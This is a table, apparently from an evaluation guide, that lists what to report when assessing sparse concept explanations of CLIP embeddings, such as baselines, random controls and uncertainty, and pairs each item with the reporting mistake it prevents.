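| Dense baseline | Result for the same model, images and class texts, with and without any centring | Mistaking a weaker baseline for a gain |
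| Main result | Cost at 8, 16 and 32 active concepts | Claiming readability for codes with hundreds of concepts |
| Full curve | Cost from the shortest codes to the dense end | Choosing the point where a method looks best |
| Counts | Average and 95th percentile of active concepts, dictionary size, and NEC or NCC for trained classifiers | Comparing percentages or different kinds of count |
| Tasks | Retrieval, fine-grained, multi-object and shifted data, each listed separately | Hiding a loss in an average or an easy task |
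| Vectors | Whether each classifier was trained and tested on dense embeddings, reconstructions or codes | Confusing a replacement for CLIP with a retrained classifier |
| Random controls | Random directions in a dictionary of equal size, and random words for trained bottlenecks | Crediting concepts with accuracy that random ones also reach |
| Class names | Curves with and without them | Counting the answer as its own explanation |
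| Selection | The held-out data used to choose the settings | Reporting a lucky setting |
| Uncertainty | Paired interval, margin, changed predictions and number of training runs | Reading "no significant difference" as no loss |
| Meaning | Concept precision, where annotations exist | Treating accurate predictions as correct explanations |
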